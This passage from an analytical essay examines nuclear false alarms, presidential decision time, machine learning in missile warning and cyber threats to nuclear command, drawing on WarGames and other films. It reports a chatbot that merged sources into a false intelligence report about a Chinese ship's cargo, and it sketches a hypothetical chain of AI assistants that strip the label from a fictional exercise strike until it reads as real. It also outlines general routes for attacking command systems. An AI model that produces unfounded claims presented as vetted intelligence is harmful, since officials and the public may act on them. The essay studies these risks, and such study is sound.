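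The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm gave the same answer as a cadet who was already right. That cadet would have no reason to switch, yet the analysis would count the unchanged answer as a rejection of correct advice. If so, the figures of 44 and 45 per cent greatly overstate algorithm aversion and give little support to the claim that it is the more common mistake.

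### What the survey leaves out

Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove West Point's training caused the difference. The members of the public took the survey in 2022, and chatbots became commonplace over the next three years. Recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, as the researchers point out, but people's willingness to trust an algorithm might. Most of the comparison group were not American, and 43 per cent were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. The cadets had also volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

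The gap between the survey and a warning centre is larger. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a questionnaire. No siren sounded, no superior was waiting for an answer, and mistakes had no consequences. They had seconds to identify each aircraft, but they never had to decide within a few minutes whether their country was under nuclear attack. The experiment does not show whether fear would make a real officer more careful than a volunteer or less able to think.

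The algorithm also gave wrong advice about half the time, whereas a modern warning system correctly detects launches day after day, and somebody who works with it may go years without seeing a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a system more reliable can therefore make the person checking it less likely to catch its errors. Petrov's system was new and he had reason to expect faults, but an officer who has used a dependable one for ten years may find it harder to disbelieve.

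The design also couldn't measure mistakes of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The officials in *A House of Dynamite* risk making this mistake when the satellites miss the launch. A survey of individuals provides little evidence about procedures, which can limit how far officers use their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders to trust a system more than it deserves can cause harm even when the operator has no bias.

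### The report about a Chinese ship

One recent case involved real military work, though not a nuclear launch. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article from September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Thorne and Biddle drew on the same incident.

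According to CNN's sources, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.

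The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false", and another said it had "almost started a war".

None of this is officially confirmed. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence responded to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error.

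Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their reports don't confirm it. Some also made it more dramatic. CNN described a plan to board the ship. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* presented this as a near-attack, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* presented it as a near miss with a third world war. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* was more careful and discussed what the episode would mean "if true". If CNN's account is right, boarding the ship would have been dangerous, but China might have responded in many ways short of war.

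If the account is accurate, people passed the error along and then caught it late, because the formatted report hid the error's origin. In November 1979, officers had direct sensor data to compare with NORAD's display, and Petrov knew that his warning came from one new satellite system. But the officers who received the report on the ship apparently saw a normal document and had no particular reason to ask whether a chatbot had supplied its main claim.

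They also had time, because preparing to board a ship takes long enough for somebody to reread the intelligence, and somebody eventually did. Officials assessing a nuclear warning would have to ask the same questions within minutes.

According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, one of CNN's sources said AI tools had made up similar information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said the technology put analysts under pressure to work faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of the sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That seems to conflict with the West Point results, since the cadets were about 22 and resisted bad advice better than other people their age. But the cadets could see the picture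 they were judging, while an analyst who asks a chatbot to combine thousands of records may have no quick way to check the answer.

Research on chatbots suggests that people often don't try to overrule a computer. Defense One (2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school in which people who used chatbots spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A chatbot's conclusion also comes with an explanation, unlike a blip on a radar screen.

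### The crews and the general in *WarGames*

A launch crew is badly placed to correct a false warning. Its members receive a coded order, not sensor data, and can check only whether the codes match, so those who refuse would refuse a justified order as readily as a mistaken one. *WarGames* nevertheless encourages viewers to think that the military loses its best safeguard when it replaces its reluctant missile officers with a computer.

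Refusals would also have to be widespread to make a difference, because two of a squadron's five crews can launch all its missiles. Crews do sometimes recognise an error, as most Russian command posts did when they received the erroneous preliminary launch command that Podvig described to Coda Story. Still, replacing the crews is dangerous mainly because it lets the computer launch missiles, and less because the crews would have noticed that the attack was simulated.

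The general is in a better position to doubt the screens, but the argument that persuades him is weaker than the film makes it seem. The computer's inventor tells him that a massive attack would be senseless. Petrov, however, had learned to expect a massive attack from the United States, so a screen full of missiles would have given him reason to believe the warning.

In the film, the officers confirm that the attack is false only when the bases report that they are unharmed. To get that report, they have to wait until the warheads should have landed, which means giving up the option to launch on warning. NORAD's officers in 1979 did not have to wait that long because they could check sensor data. The general in the film also has the computer's inventor beside him, which is more expert help than Petrov had or than a real commander could count on in the middle of the night.

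## Decision time, and what machine learning would change

A president who wanted to fire the American land-based missiles before losing them could not wait for proof as the general in *WarGames* does. The time for the president's decision is whatever remains of the attacking missiles' flight once everyone else has done their part:

*D* = *F* − *W* − *L*

Here *D* is the president's decision time and *F* is the flight time. *W* is how long it takes to detect and assess the attack, connect the president and explain the options. *L* is how long it takes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos.

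### Counting the minutes

On Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, *W* and *L* each take about ten minutes and the first warheads explode after 27, so the president has seven minutes to decide. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a missile from a submarine stationed close to the United States could arrive in 15 minutes. The two submarine columns below apply the steps of his Russian timeline to that shorter flight, as a rough calculation that Blair did not publish.

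| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Submarine missile, same procedure | Submarine missile, shortened procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Detecting and assessing the attack | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching the president | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Briefing the president | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Checking the president's identity and sending the order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking codes and unlocking missiles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
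| Firing all the land-based missiles | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 7 | −5 | 0.5 |

The normal procedure does not fit into 15 minutes. Even if the president decided instantly, the last missiles would leave five minutes after the first explosions. The final column assumes that the president is already on the line and that the head of STRATCOM gives the briefing in 30 seconds, which Blair says can happen when the threat is high. If planners accepted launching only the first missiles in time, they could add up to five minutes to each result. The silos are also far inland, so missiles aimed at them might take longer to arrive than missiles aimed at the coast.

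Even in the Russian case, the president might have no radar confirmation for most of the seven minutes, since on Blair's timeline it could take until the fifteenth minute.

Other estimates of the president's decision time in a Russian attack range from two minutes to about ten. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes, and Blair's 2018 article says six or less in some situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, after deducting the time needed to rule out a false alarm. (Launch under attack is another name for launch on warning.) According to a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair allows ten minutes for the last missile to leave, so using RAND's figure instead would give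 the president about three more minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 18 to 28 minutes, but that has to cover detection, assessment and briefing as well as the decision.

Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that missiles from Soviet submarines off the American coast could arrive in six minutes. Blair cited this figure in 2014 to argue that launch on warning was impractical, because such an attack could have destroyed Washington before anyone reached the president. Reagan's figure is a flight time and is easily confused with the six minutes that Blair later gave for the president's deliberation.

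### Why silos create the deadline

Only the land-based missiles, which number up to 400 and make up a minority of the American arsenal, have to launch before the Russian warheads arrive. On Blair's timeline, submarines begin launching 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian attack starts, when warheads have already been exploding in the United States for several minutes. Bombers based in the United States fire their missiles or drop their bombs after eight to twelve hours.

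A state that can ride out an attack can replace *F* in the formula with how long its surviving forces and communications will last. Blair wrote that submarines could wait months for orders. He wanted the United States to scrap both its silo-based missiles and the option to launch on warning.

Surviving missiles are useless unless leaders and communications also survive to order their launch. The United States keeps a command aircraft ready to take off within minutes, and Knight-Boyle describes another that can pass a launch order to submarines or launch the silo-based missiles itself. But Blair considered the command system acutely vulnerable. If he is right, replacing silos with submarines would remove the need to launch before the silos are hit, but leaders would still have to give the order before an attack disabled the command system.

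These deadlines came from missile flight times rather than from computers. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair says that officials set up the launch protocol in the early 1960s because land-based missiles could arrive in 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles in 15. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 history by the Strategic Air Command suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to submarine attacks on the silos. Based on the figures in the table, launching on warning is also hardest in a submarine attack.

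Congress later asked for a study of how to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), the resulting study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises. It recommended better warning, better-prepared advisers and forces that could more easily survive an attack. But it also recommended keeping the ability to launch quickly, because an enemy who expects a prompt reply has less reason to attack and a president may need the option in an extreme case.

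Supporters of this position point out that nothing compels a president to use the option. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American forces can withstand a first attack. A critique from inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

The president is legally free to wait, but procedure can work against waiting. Blair wrote that nuclear exercises still featured "jamming", in which officers press the president for a quick decision, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues also said that the conference should not pressure the president to decide. If advisers have practised only quick decisions, they will have to improvise when a president asks to wait.

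### The clock in the films

Officials in *A House of Dynamite* have 18 minutes, more than twice the seven on Blair's timeline, but the 18 include the time they spend assessing the missile and finding one another. About as much time would remain in a 30-minute flight if satellites missed the launch and a radar found the missile 10 to 15 minutes after launch.

The film is less convincing about why the president must retaliate within that time. One missile heading for Chicago cannot destroy 400 silos spread over several states, so the president could order the same retaliation an hour or a week later. Not knowing who fired the missile is another reason to wait. The 18 minutes do limit the time for intercepting the missile or warning people in Chicago. Chambers and colleagues thought the most likely reason for a prompt American nuclear strike was an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional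 war, and that this would create pressure to respond within hours or a few days.

Officials might still behave as they do in the film. They have rehearsed for a massive attack in which the United States would lose its silos if they hesitated, and they would have to notice quickly that this attack was different.

In *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films, the machine makes war too fast for anyone to stop. The table suggests that faster machines would instead give the president more time to decide, as long as nobody changed the rest of the procedure. Preparing for and carrying out the president's decision takes about 20 minutes, much of which people spend talking, checking codes and getting one another on the line.

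These stories therefore tend to reverse cause and effect. The proposal for an American "dead hand" that Farabaugh opposed, for example, was a response to fast enemy weapons. *Fail-Safe* leaves more time for decisions, since its bombers are slow enough for the president to telephone Moscow.

But computers do contribute to the time pressure. A country that could not detect missiles in flight would have no warning to launch on, so its leaders would not face a seven-minute deadline. Fast sensors and computers gave presidents the option to launch on warning, and military doctrine then made that choice urgent.

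### What the United States has and what it plans

Machine learning could change this timetable. Older warning programs followed rules written by programmers, whereas machine-learning software learns patterns from examples. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, explains that a rules-based program gives the same answer each time and people can trace its logic. A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, can be much harder to explain.

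Most public information about machine learning in American missile warning concerns plans. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the systems now in service as "semi-automated". They detect and track possible launches, and operators interpret the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss.

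General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making while people kept authority over it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). His memorandum also told the Pentagon to make these systems controllable and accountable. The order is not evidence that any particular warning centre has adopted AI.

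The modernisation that has reached the field includes communications equipment. In a report on the programme, the Congressional Research Service quotes February 2024 testimony that one group of communications satellites was fully deployed and its command-post terminals were nearly so. The Space Force does not expect the replacement satellites to start operating until 2032.

Other writers think AI is arriving faster. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) claims that nuclear-armed states are rapidly adding AI to their nuclear operations. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that the AI the United States used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. These accounts are a reason to ask governments for details. They do not establish that a learning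 system already judges whether an American missile warning is real, though secrecy makes that hard to rule out.

### How much time machine learning could save

Messmer gives the case for AI in early warning. A program can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more data, so it could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

Machine learning would probably save little time after a launch. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams have about three minutes to assess the satellite data. Software that did their work instantly would give the president ten minutes instead of seven in the Russian case. The next five minutes are spent mainly on reaching people, which better pattern recognition would not speed up. In the submarine case with the normal procedure, saving three minutes would still leave the process two minutes too long.

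Accuracy may matter more than speed, because a president with reliable evidence would spend less time deciding whether to believe it. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Both would be useful, but neither would have prevented the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which began in the warning system's computers, not its sensors.

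Software could save more time by finding signs of an attack before any missile launches. Chambers and colleagues recommended better warning of this kind so that advisers could prepare options earlier, though they did not tie it to AI. But the evidence at that stage is weaker. Blair wrote that the Cold War's close calls never reached the president, whereas recent presidents had received warnings of ambiguous threats several times. The New Republic also raises concerns about "left of launch" operations, in which a state uses early intelligence to disable an enemy's weapons before they can fire. The extra hours could then make a first strike more tempting.

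Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation makes an argument that does not depend on saving time. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes software that predicts how an enemy would respond to American actions. His example is an American attack with conventional weapons on a naval base in Hainan, in southern China. The software might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, and people would keep control of targets and decisions.

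Peters thinks it would be irresponsible not to use a model that predicted enemy reactions better than people could. That is hard to dispute, but someone would first have to show that the model did predict them better.

### Learning about attacks without any attacks

Warning software would have plenty of examples of missile launches, but none of a nuclear attack on the United States. The low end of Hayes's range for the American satellites is six launches a shift, or more than 2,000 a year at one shift a day. A program that labelled every launch "not an attack" would have a perfect record on these examples and would miss a real attack.

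Past launches can help to measure false alarms, within limits. Suppose that testers ran a program on 10,000 harmless launches and it never mistook one for an attack. They could then be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000, because a program with that error rate would still pass the test about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

If the warning system had to judge 10,000 launches a year, the test would still be consistent with up to three false attack warnings a year. Testing the program on harmless launches, however many, could not show how often it would miss a real attack.

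The calculation also assumes that future launches will resemble those in the test. Machine-learning systems often fail when launches differ from those in the test, and they may give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. Messmer thinks the difference between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to safe use in nuclear decisions. In a war, satellites might detect many missiles from unfamiliar places while damaged sensors sent incomplete data. Developers could train the program on simulations of such a war, but the simulations would be based on their guesses about it.

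Older software can be brittle too, as Petrov's false alarm showed. A more recent example, from War on the Rocks, is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software was responsible for fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Neither failure depended on machine learning. A mistake in a neural network is harder to find, since there may be no line of code for an engineer to correct.

An officer would be even less likely to find the mistake during an alert. The Irregular Warfare Center imagines an official who learns from an AI system that a launch is 94 per cent probable but cannot reconstruct how the system reached that figure. Petrov at least knew how his satellites worked and that they could fail. For the same reason, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it misleading to describe AI as just "decision support". The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear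 Command and Control* warns that AI could create false confidence in the information leaders receive, including when it enters through conventional sensors and intelligence systems.

The number would also be hard to test. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the events they call 94 per cent likely, about 94 per cent happen. People can check this for rain and could partly check it for missile launches, but they can't check it for nuclear attacks on the United States, because there have been none. Peters's 2 per cent chance of a strike on Hawaii has the same problem. Human experts lack experience of nuclear war too, but a president can ask them for their reasons and find out whether they disagree.

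Simulations are a poor substitute for experience. Peters cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. However, Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes preliminary experiments from 2026 in which AI players sometimes avoided war until researchers changed the objective of the game. Neither result gives the probability that AI would cause a real war. Together they suggest that a model's forecast of Chinese behaviour could depend heavily on how its designers described China's aims.

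### An exercise that loses its label

Eurasia Review's October 2026 article is mainly about a different problem, in which AI tools pass an invented event to one another until it looks real. In its example, a military exercise includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. During this process, the label marking the strike as fictional disappears. An officer then receives three documents that seem to confirm one another but all come from the same invention.

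The article states that this chain of failures is hypothetical. It mentions two real events: an American planning exercise that tested AI tools with British and Polish partners, and a NATO exercise with about 8,000 participants. Neither the US Army nor NATO reported that AI had caused exercise material to escape.

The idea is plausible because versions of its separate steps have happened. Simulated missiles appeared on live warning screens in 1979. If CNN's account of the Chinese ship is right, an analyst in 2026 made a chatbot's mistake more credible by using AI to format it as an intelligence report. Nobody has shown that the steps would combine as the article describes, or that the result would reach a nuclear warning centre.

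An officer with three written briefings and no direct sensor data might first have to find out that the briefings all came from one source. The article therefore proposes that the exercise label stay attached through every summary and export, and that training software have temporary permissions that do not let it issue real orders. It also recommends that organisers deliberately remove a label to see how far the fictional event spreads. That test would provide better evidence about the danger than the scenario does.

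### Where the saved minutes would go

If software did shorten the assessment by three minutes, commanders could use that time to wait for radar confirmation. Alternatively, they could call the president three minutes earlier and still expect an answer before the radars reported. General Cotton's promise to "accelerate" decisions is compatible with either choice.

Peters quotes retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who writes that the risks of significantly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. An enemy might also respond to faster American warning by stationing missiles closer or making them harder to detect, which would use up the time gained.

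There is little evidence that the military would absorb the saved minutes this way. The nearest example is Blair's complaint that exercises still pressed for decisions in six minutes or less after Obama had asked for more time. Blair was a critic of the launch protocol, and his example doesn't involve AI. Still, it suggests that officials would have to reserve any extra minutes explicitly, perhaps with a rule that nobody may ask the president for a launch decision before a second type of sensor has reported. This rule would work for many attacks from Russia, but a missile from a nearby submarine might land before the second sensor reported.

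Faster analysis would give the president about three more minutes, even if commanders passed on all the time they saved. Giving up on saving the silos could add hours or more, if the president and the communications links survived. Chambers and colleagues rejected that option because it might weaken deterrence, and better software would not settle their disagreement with Blair.

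## Whether an outsider could start a nuclear war through a computer

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 had innocent causes, such as a faulty chip, a badly run test or sunlight on clouds. In *WarGames*, a teenager causes a false alarm from his bedroom. This requires that he can reach the military's computer and get past its password, and that the computer's simulations appear on the screens officers use for real warnings. After the officers learn that the attack was simulated, the danger continues only because the computer can also launch missiles by itself.

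### Reaching the computer

In WarGames, the boy has his computer dial one telephone number after another until the military's computer answers. Real launch systems are much harder to reach. General Kehler, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2013 that much of the nuclear command system was old equipment and that some of it was "point to point, hard-wired", which made an outside attack very difficult. Because the equipment was old, his testimony is also some evidence about systems at the time of the film.

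In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), the British political scientist Andrew Futter quotes this testimony and adds that nuclear command systems are almost certainly air-gapped, or physically separate from the internet and other outside networks. The introduction to his later book, *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), is titled "War games redux?"

An air gap, the separation of a computer from outside networks, does not always keep malware out. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had one, but the Stuxnet worm still got in and damaged the plant's centrifuges, probably after an employee unknowingly carried it in on a USB drive. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a study for the think tank Chatham House, makes a similar point about submarines, which are cut off from outside networks under water but not necessarily during maintenance in port.

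Attackers using these routes would need to get close to the equipment or pass a corrupted device to someone who works at the site. In *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) writes that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities". That estimate may be out of date. AI agents broke into company networks during tests in 2026, and such tools could reduce the skill an attacker needs, though they would not provide physical access to a missile base.

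Unal and Lewis also report the more alarming claim that a review under President Obama found American Minuteman missile silos vulnerable because of an internet connection. Their source is a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, who knew the missile force well, but an official document would be much better evidence for something so surprising.

Modernisation could make command systems easier to reach. A former official told Futter that old age protected the equipment Britain would use to fire its missiles. Newer systems would do more, and faster, but they would also contain more software and connections, and therefore more mistakes for an intruder to find.

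### The password

The boy gets in with a password that the computer's inventor left for himself. This is one of the more realistic parts of the film, judging by GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams tried to break into American weapons under development. Nearly all the weapons had weaknesses serious enough to threaten their missions.

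One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems still used the default passwords that came with commercial software. A two-person team took an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

The operators were not much of an obstacle. One team worked undetected for several weeks. On another system the intruder alarm worked, but it went off so often that operators had stopped paying attention to it. A third team briefly shut a system down by restarting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

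GAO did not name the weapons, so its findings do not show that anyone broke into a nuclear system. It also warned that developers might fix a weakness before a weapon entered service, though in one case they had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. One Pentagon tester told GAO that the speed of a break-in means little, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on it.

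The officials in charge of these weapons generally believed they were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar complaint about his own government. In a foreword to Futter's book, which International Policy Digest reviewed, he writes that the government ignored the risks hackers posed to nuclear weapons.

### The screens

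NORAD built a separate test centre after 1979, which made it less likely that a simulation would accidentally reach its live screens again. The centre does not rule out someone putting one there deliberately, and one of GAO's test teams did something close to that on an unnamed weapon. The team could see what the operators saw in real time and manipulate the system while they watched.

The best-known military case involves hiding a real attack rather than faking one. In 2007, non-stealth Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria without being detected by air defences. Israel reportedly used a program that let it see what Syrian radars were detecting and then take control of them. Futter accepts that the details are unclear and calls the use of the program "alleged".

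Futter also treats the American false alarms as evidence about hackers, and quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who said, "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." Futter gives the wrong month for the 1979 simulation and repeats the story about a technician's tape, but neither mistake affects this argument. A more serious problem is that the accidents began inside NORAD, on equipment its staff could touch. They prove that false data could travel from a test computer or a faulty chip to the command posts, but not that an outsider could have put it there.

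### The launch codes

The film's final danger depends on the decision to replace the missile crews with a computer. Once the computer controls the missiles, it needs only the ten-character launch code, which it guesses one character at a time.

With 26 letters and ten digits to choose from, there are

36¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵

possible codes of that length. A computer that made a million guesses a second would need about 116 years to try them all. But if the lock confirmed each correct character separately, as it does in the film, the computer would need at most 36 guesses per character, or 360 altogether. The suspense therefore depends on a remarkably bad lock.

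In the real American system, crews still have to turn their keys, so a correct code would not be enough. An intruder would have to send an order that the crews accepted as genuine, or bypass them by interfering with the launch equipment. The order is the more plausible target, since hackers could have taken over the Navy's radio station in the 1990s. Futter also cites a claim that hackers have tried to break into a Navy radio system of this kind.

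A fully automatic system would be more exposed to hackers. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Nautilus Institute, considers what would happen if hackers could connect to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. They might disable it by disconnecting its sensors, or trigger it deliberately or by mistake. The character Dr. Strangelove assumes the machine is reliable because nobody can interfere with it.

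### Four kinds of attack

Outsiders could attack a nuclear command system without trying to launch a missile. Futter divides attacks into those that enable a launch and those that disable weapons or the systems that control them. He bases this division on Peter Feaver's "always/never dilemma". Leaders want weapons that always work when ordered and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one goal can make the other harder to achieve.

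| Attack | What the attacker would need | What might stop it | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a launch directly | Control of launch equipment, or an order that passes every check | Codes, and crews who must act on the order | The Navy radio station in the 1990s, a weakness that investigators found |
| Feeding false data into warning | Access to sensor data or to a computer that processes it | Officers who can see data from another source | The reported deception of Syrian radars in 2007 |
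| Cutting communications | A way to jam, damage or disable the links | Backup links that work differently | The loss of contact with 50 American missiles in 2010, which was a fault |
| Corrupting equipment | Help from a supplier or an insider, whether or not they know it | Inspection and testing before use | Stuxnet, if an employee carried it into the plant |

Specialists generally consider a direct launch by an outsider the least likely scenario. Futter thinks hacking into weapons software would probably be very difficult, though far from impossible. Unal told the New Statesman that communications and command were the most vulnerable parts of the system, and that the "most worrisome part" was a leader making a bad decision because of misinformation. These specialists don't have access to secret systems, and there are too few cases to turn their judgments into probabilities.

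Still, there is a good reason for the ranking. An outsider who deceives the president doesn't have to defeat the codes, locks and crews that guard against a direct launch, because the president's order is genuine and passes every check.

The deception would have to be convincing, since officers rejected the American false alarms when one source contradicted another. But Unal and Lewis warn that comparing two types of sensor can fail if attackers have interfered with the communications that carry the data. Attackers could then cause deliberately what a shared processor once caused by accident, when it made two sensors seem to agree.

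An attacker, unlike a faulty chip, can also choose when to cause a false alarm. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year at random, and leaders seriously expect a nuclear attack for one week in every ten years. An alarm would fall in such a week only about once in 520 years. A hacker who wanted a false alarm to be believed would wait for such a week. Officers' dismissals of false alarms in quieter times are therefore even weaker evidence that they would dismiss a deliberate one.

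An outsider who cut communications could make a war more likely without launching anything, because people use links like these to find out that a warning is false. Strategic Air Command staff checked the false missile warnings of June 1980 by telephoning NORAD. If the telephones had failed at the same time, the staff might have taken the silence as confirmation of an attack.

Corrupted equipment is harder to rank because an attacker could use it to carry out any of the other attacks. Sabotage through suppliers has a longer record than the rest. According to Futter, the CIA fed defective computer chips and altered software to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and the United States and Israel modified vacuum pumps bound for Iran in the 1990s so they would break down. Unal and Lewis note that debris from a North Korean rocket launched in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and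 South Korea. In most of these cases, the aim was or would be to make a weapon or a factory fail. A saboteur would need far more control to make a missile launch than to make it fail.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, a launch control centre at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for nearly 45 minutes with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force at the time. The cause was a hardware fault, and investigators found no sign of an attack. The event still shows how people react when they lose contact with nuclear weapons and do not yet know why.

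*No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who said that a control centre "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot. Three days later, Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reported that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and that the same type of part had failed at two other missile bases in the late 1990s. Futter writes that a circuit card had come loose. These accounts are compatible, since a faulty or loose card could have made the centre transmit at the wrong time.

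Officials said that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that the United States could still have fired them. According to *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), the backup systems for firing them were not running because the country was not on high alert. In a crisis, an aircraft crew could have taken over. The Federation of American Scientists also considered the incident unimportant for national security, and estimated that the missiles made up about 3 per cent of the arsenal ready for use.

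*Loss of Control*, published by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, is less reassuring and states that the crews lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. This doesn't contradict the official account, because although the crews may have lost one safeguard, an intruder would still have had to get into the launch network and produce a valid order. Blair later went further and claimed that the Air Force had found similar defective parts that a hacker could exploit, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Nukes 'Vulnerable' To Debilitating Cyber Attacks*. Officials did not mention this in the first days, but they had not finished investigating.

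The time it took to rule out an intruder is more worrying than the fault itself. Security forces spent several hours inspecting all 50 launch sites to check that nobody had broken in. If the links had failed during a crisis, the president might have had to decide what the failure meant long before anyone had looked at the silos. In GAO's tests, operators mistook an attack for one of their system's usual crashes. In both situations, a fault and an attack looked much the same from the control room.

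### Who would do it, and why

A lone hacker is unlikely to have everything these attacks require. Unal and Lewis consider other states the biggest threat, since they already have the skills and have reason to neutralise an enemy's weapons. In *When Cyber Meets Nuclear*, published in Russia in Global Affairs, Futter argues that states will usually want to disable nuclear weapons, while terrorists are more likely to want someone to use them. A government that tricked a rival into believing it was under nuclear attack would risk becoming the target of the response. Those with the strongest motive to cause a launch like the one threatened in *WarGames* therefore mostly lack the means.

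This division is reassuring about deliberate attacks but not about accidental ones. To disable a missile, a state has to break into the system well beforehand and leave something behind. The United States has openly discussed stopping missiles before they launch, and Futter thinks it possible that American hackers caused some of North Korea's failed missile tests. If a country found such an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis, it could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack, because the two look alike at first, and it might assume an attack. Its leaders could also doubt that their missiles would work later, which would give them a reason to use the missiles sooner or to loosen the controls against unauthorised use.

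In a more realistic *WarGames*, the hacker would work for an intelligence service, spend years breaking into the system and try to stop missiles from launching. The war would start because somebody discovered the intrusion. The film is right that nuclear computers can have weak passwords and that officers may believe false information on their screens. Its hero is less realistic, because he wants to play a game, reaches the launch computer in an evening and nearly causes a launch that almost no capable attacker would want.

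A teenager could more easily spread a false report in public. In July 2014, hackers took over an Israeli military Twitter account and announced that rockets had hit the nuclear facility at Dimona. In January 2018, a worker pressed the wrong button and sent people in Hawaii a message to take shelter from a missile, with the words "this is not a drill". The correction came 38 minutes later. That alert was an accident, but Unal pointed out to the New Statesman that an attacker could cause similar trouble without touching a weapon. Neither message came from a military warning system, and sensor data could have contradicted both. Such messages would be most dangerous alongside other false evidence, when leaders already expected an attack.

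People can also become too suspicious. Sharon Weiner, a professor at American University, told Coda Story that officials might assume that an enemy had faked accurate data. A hacker could exploit that doubt without changing any data, by letting the other side discover that he had been inside the system.

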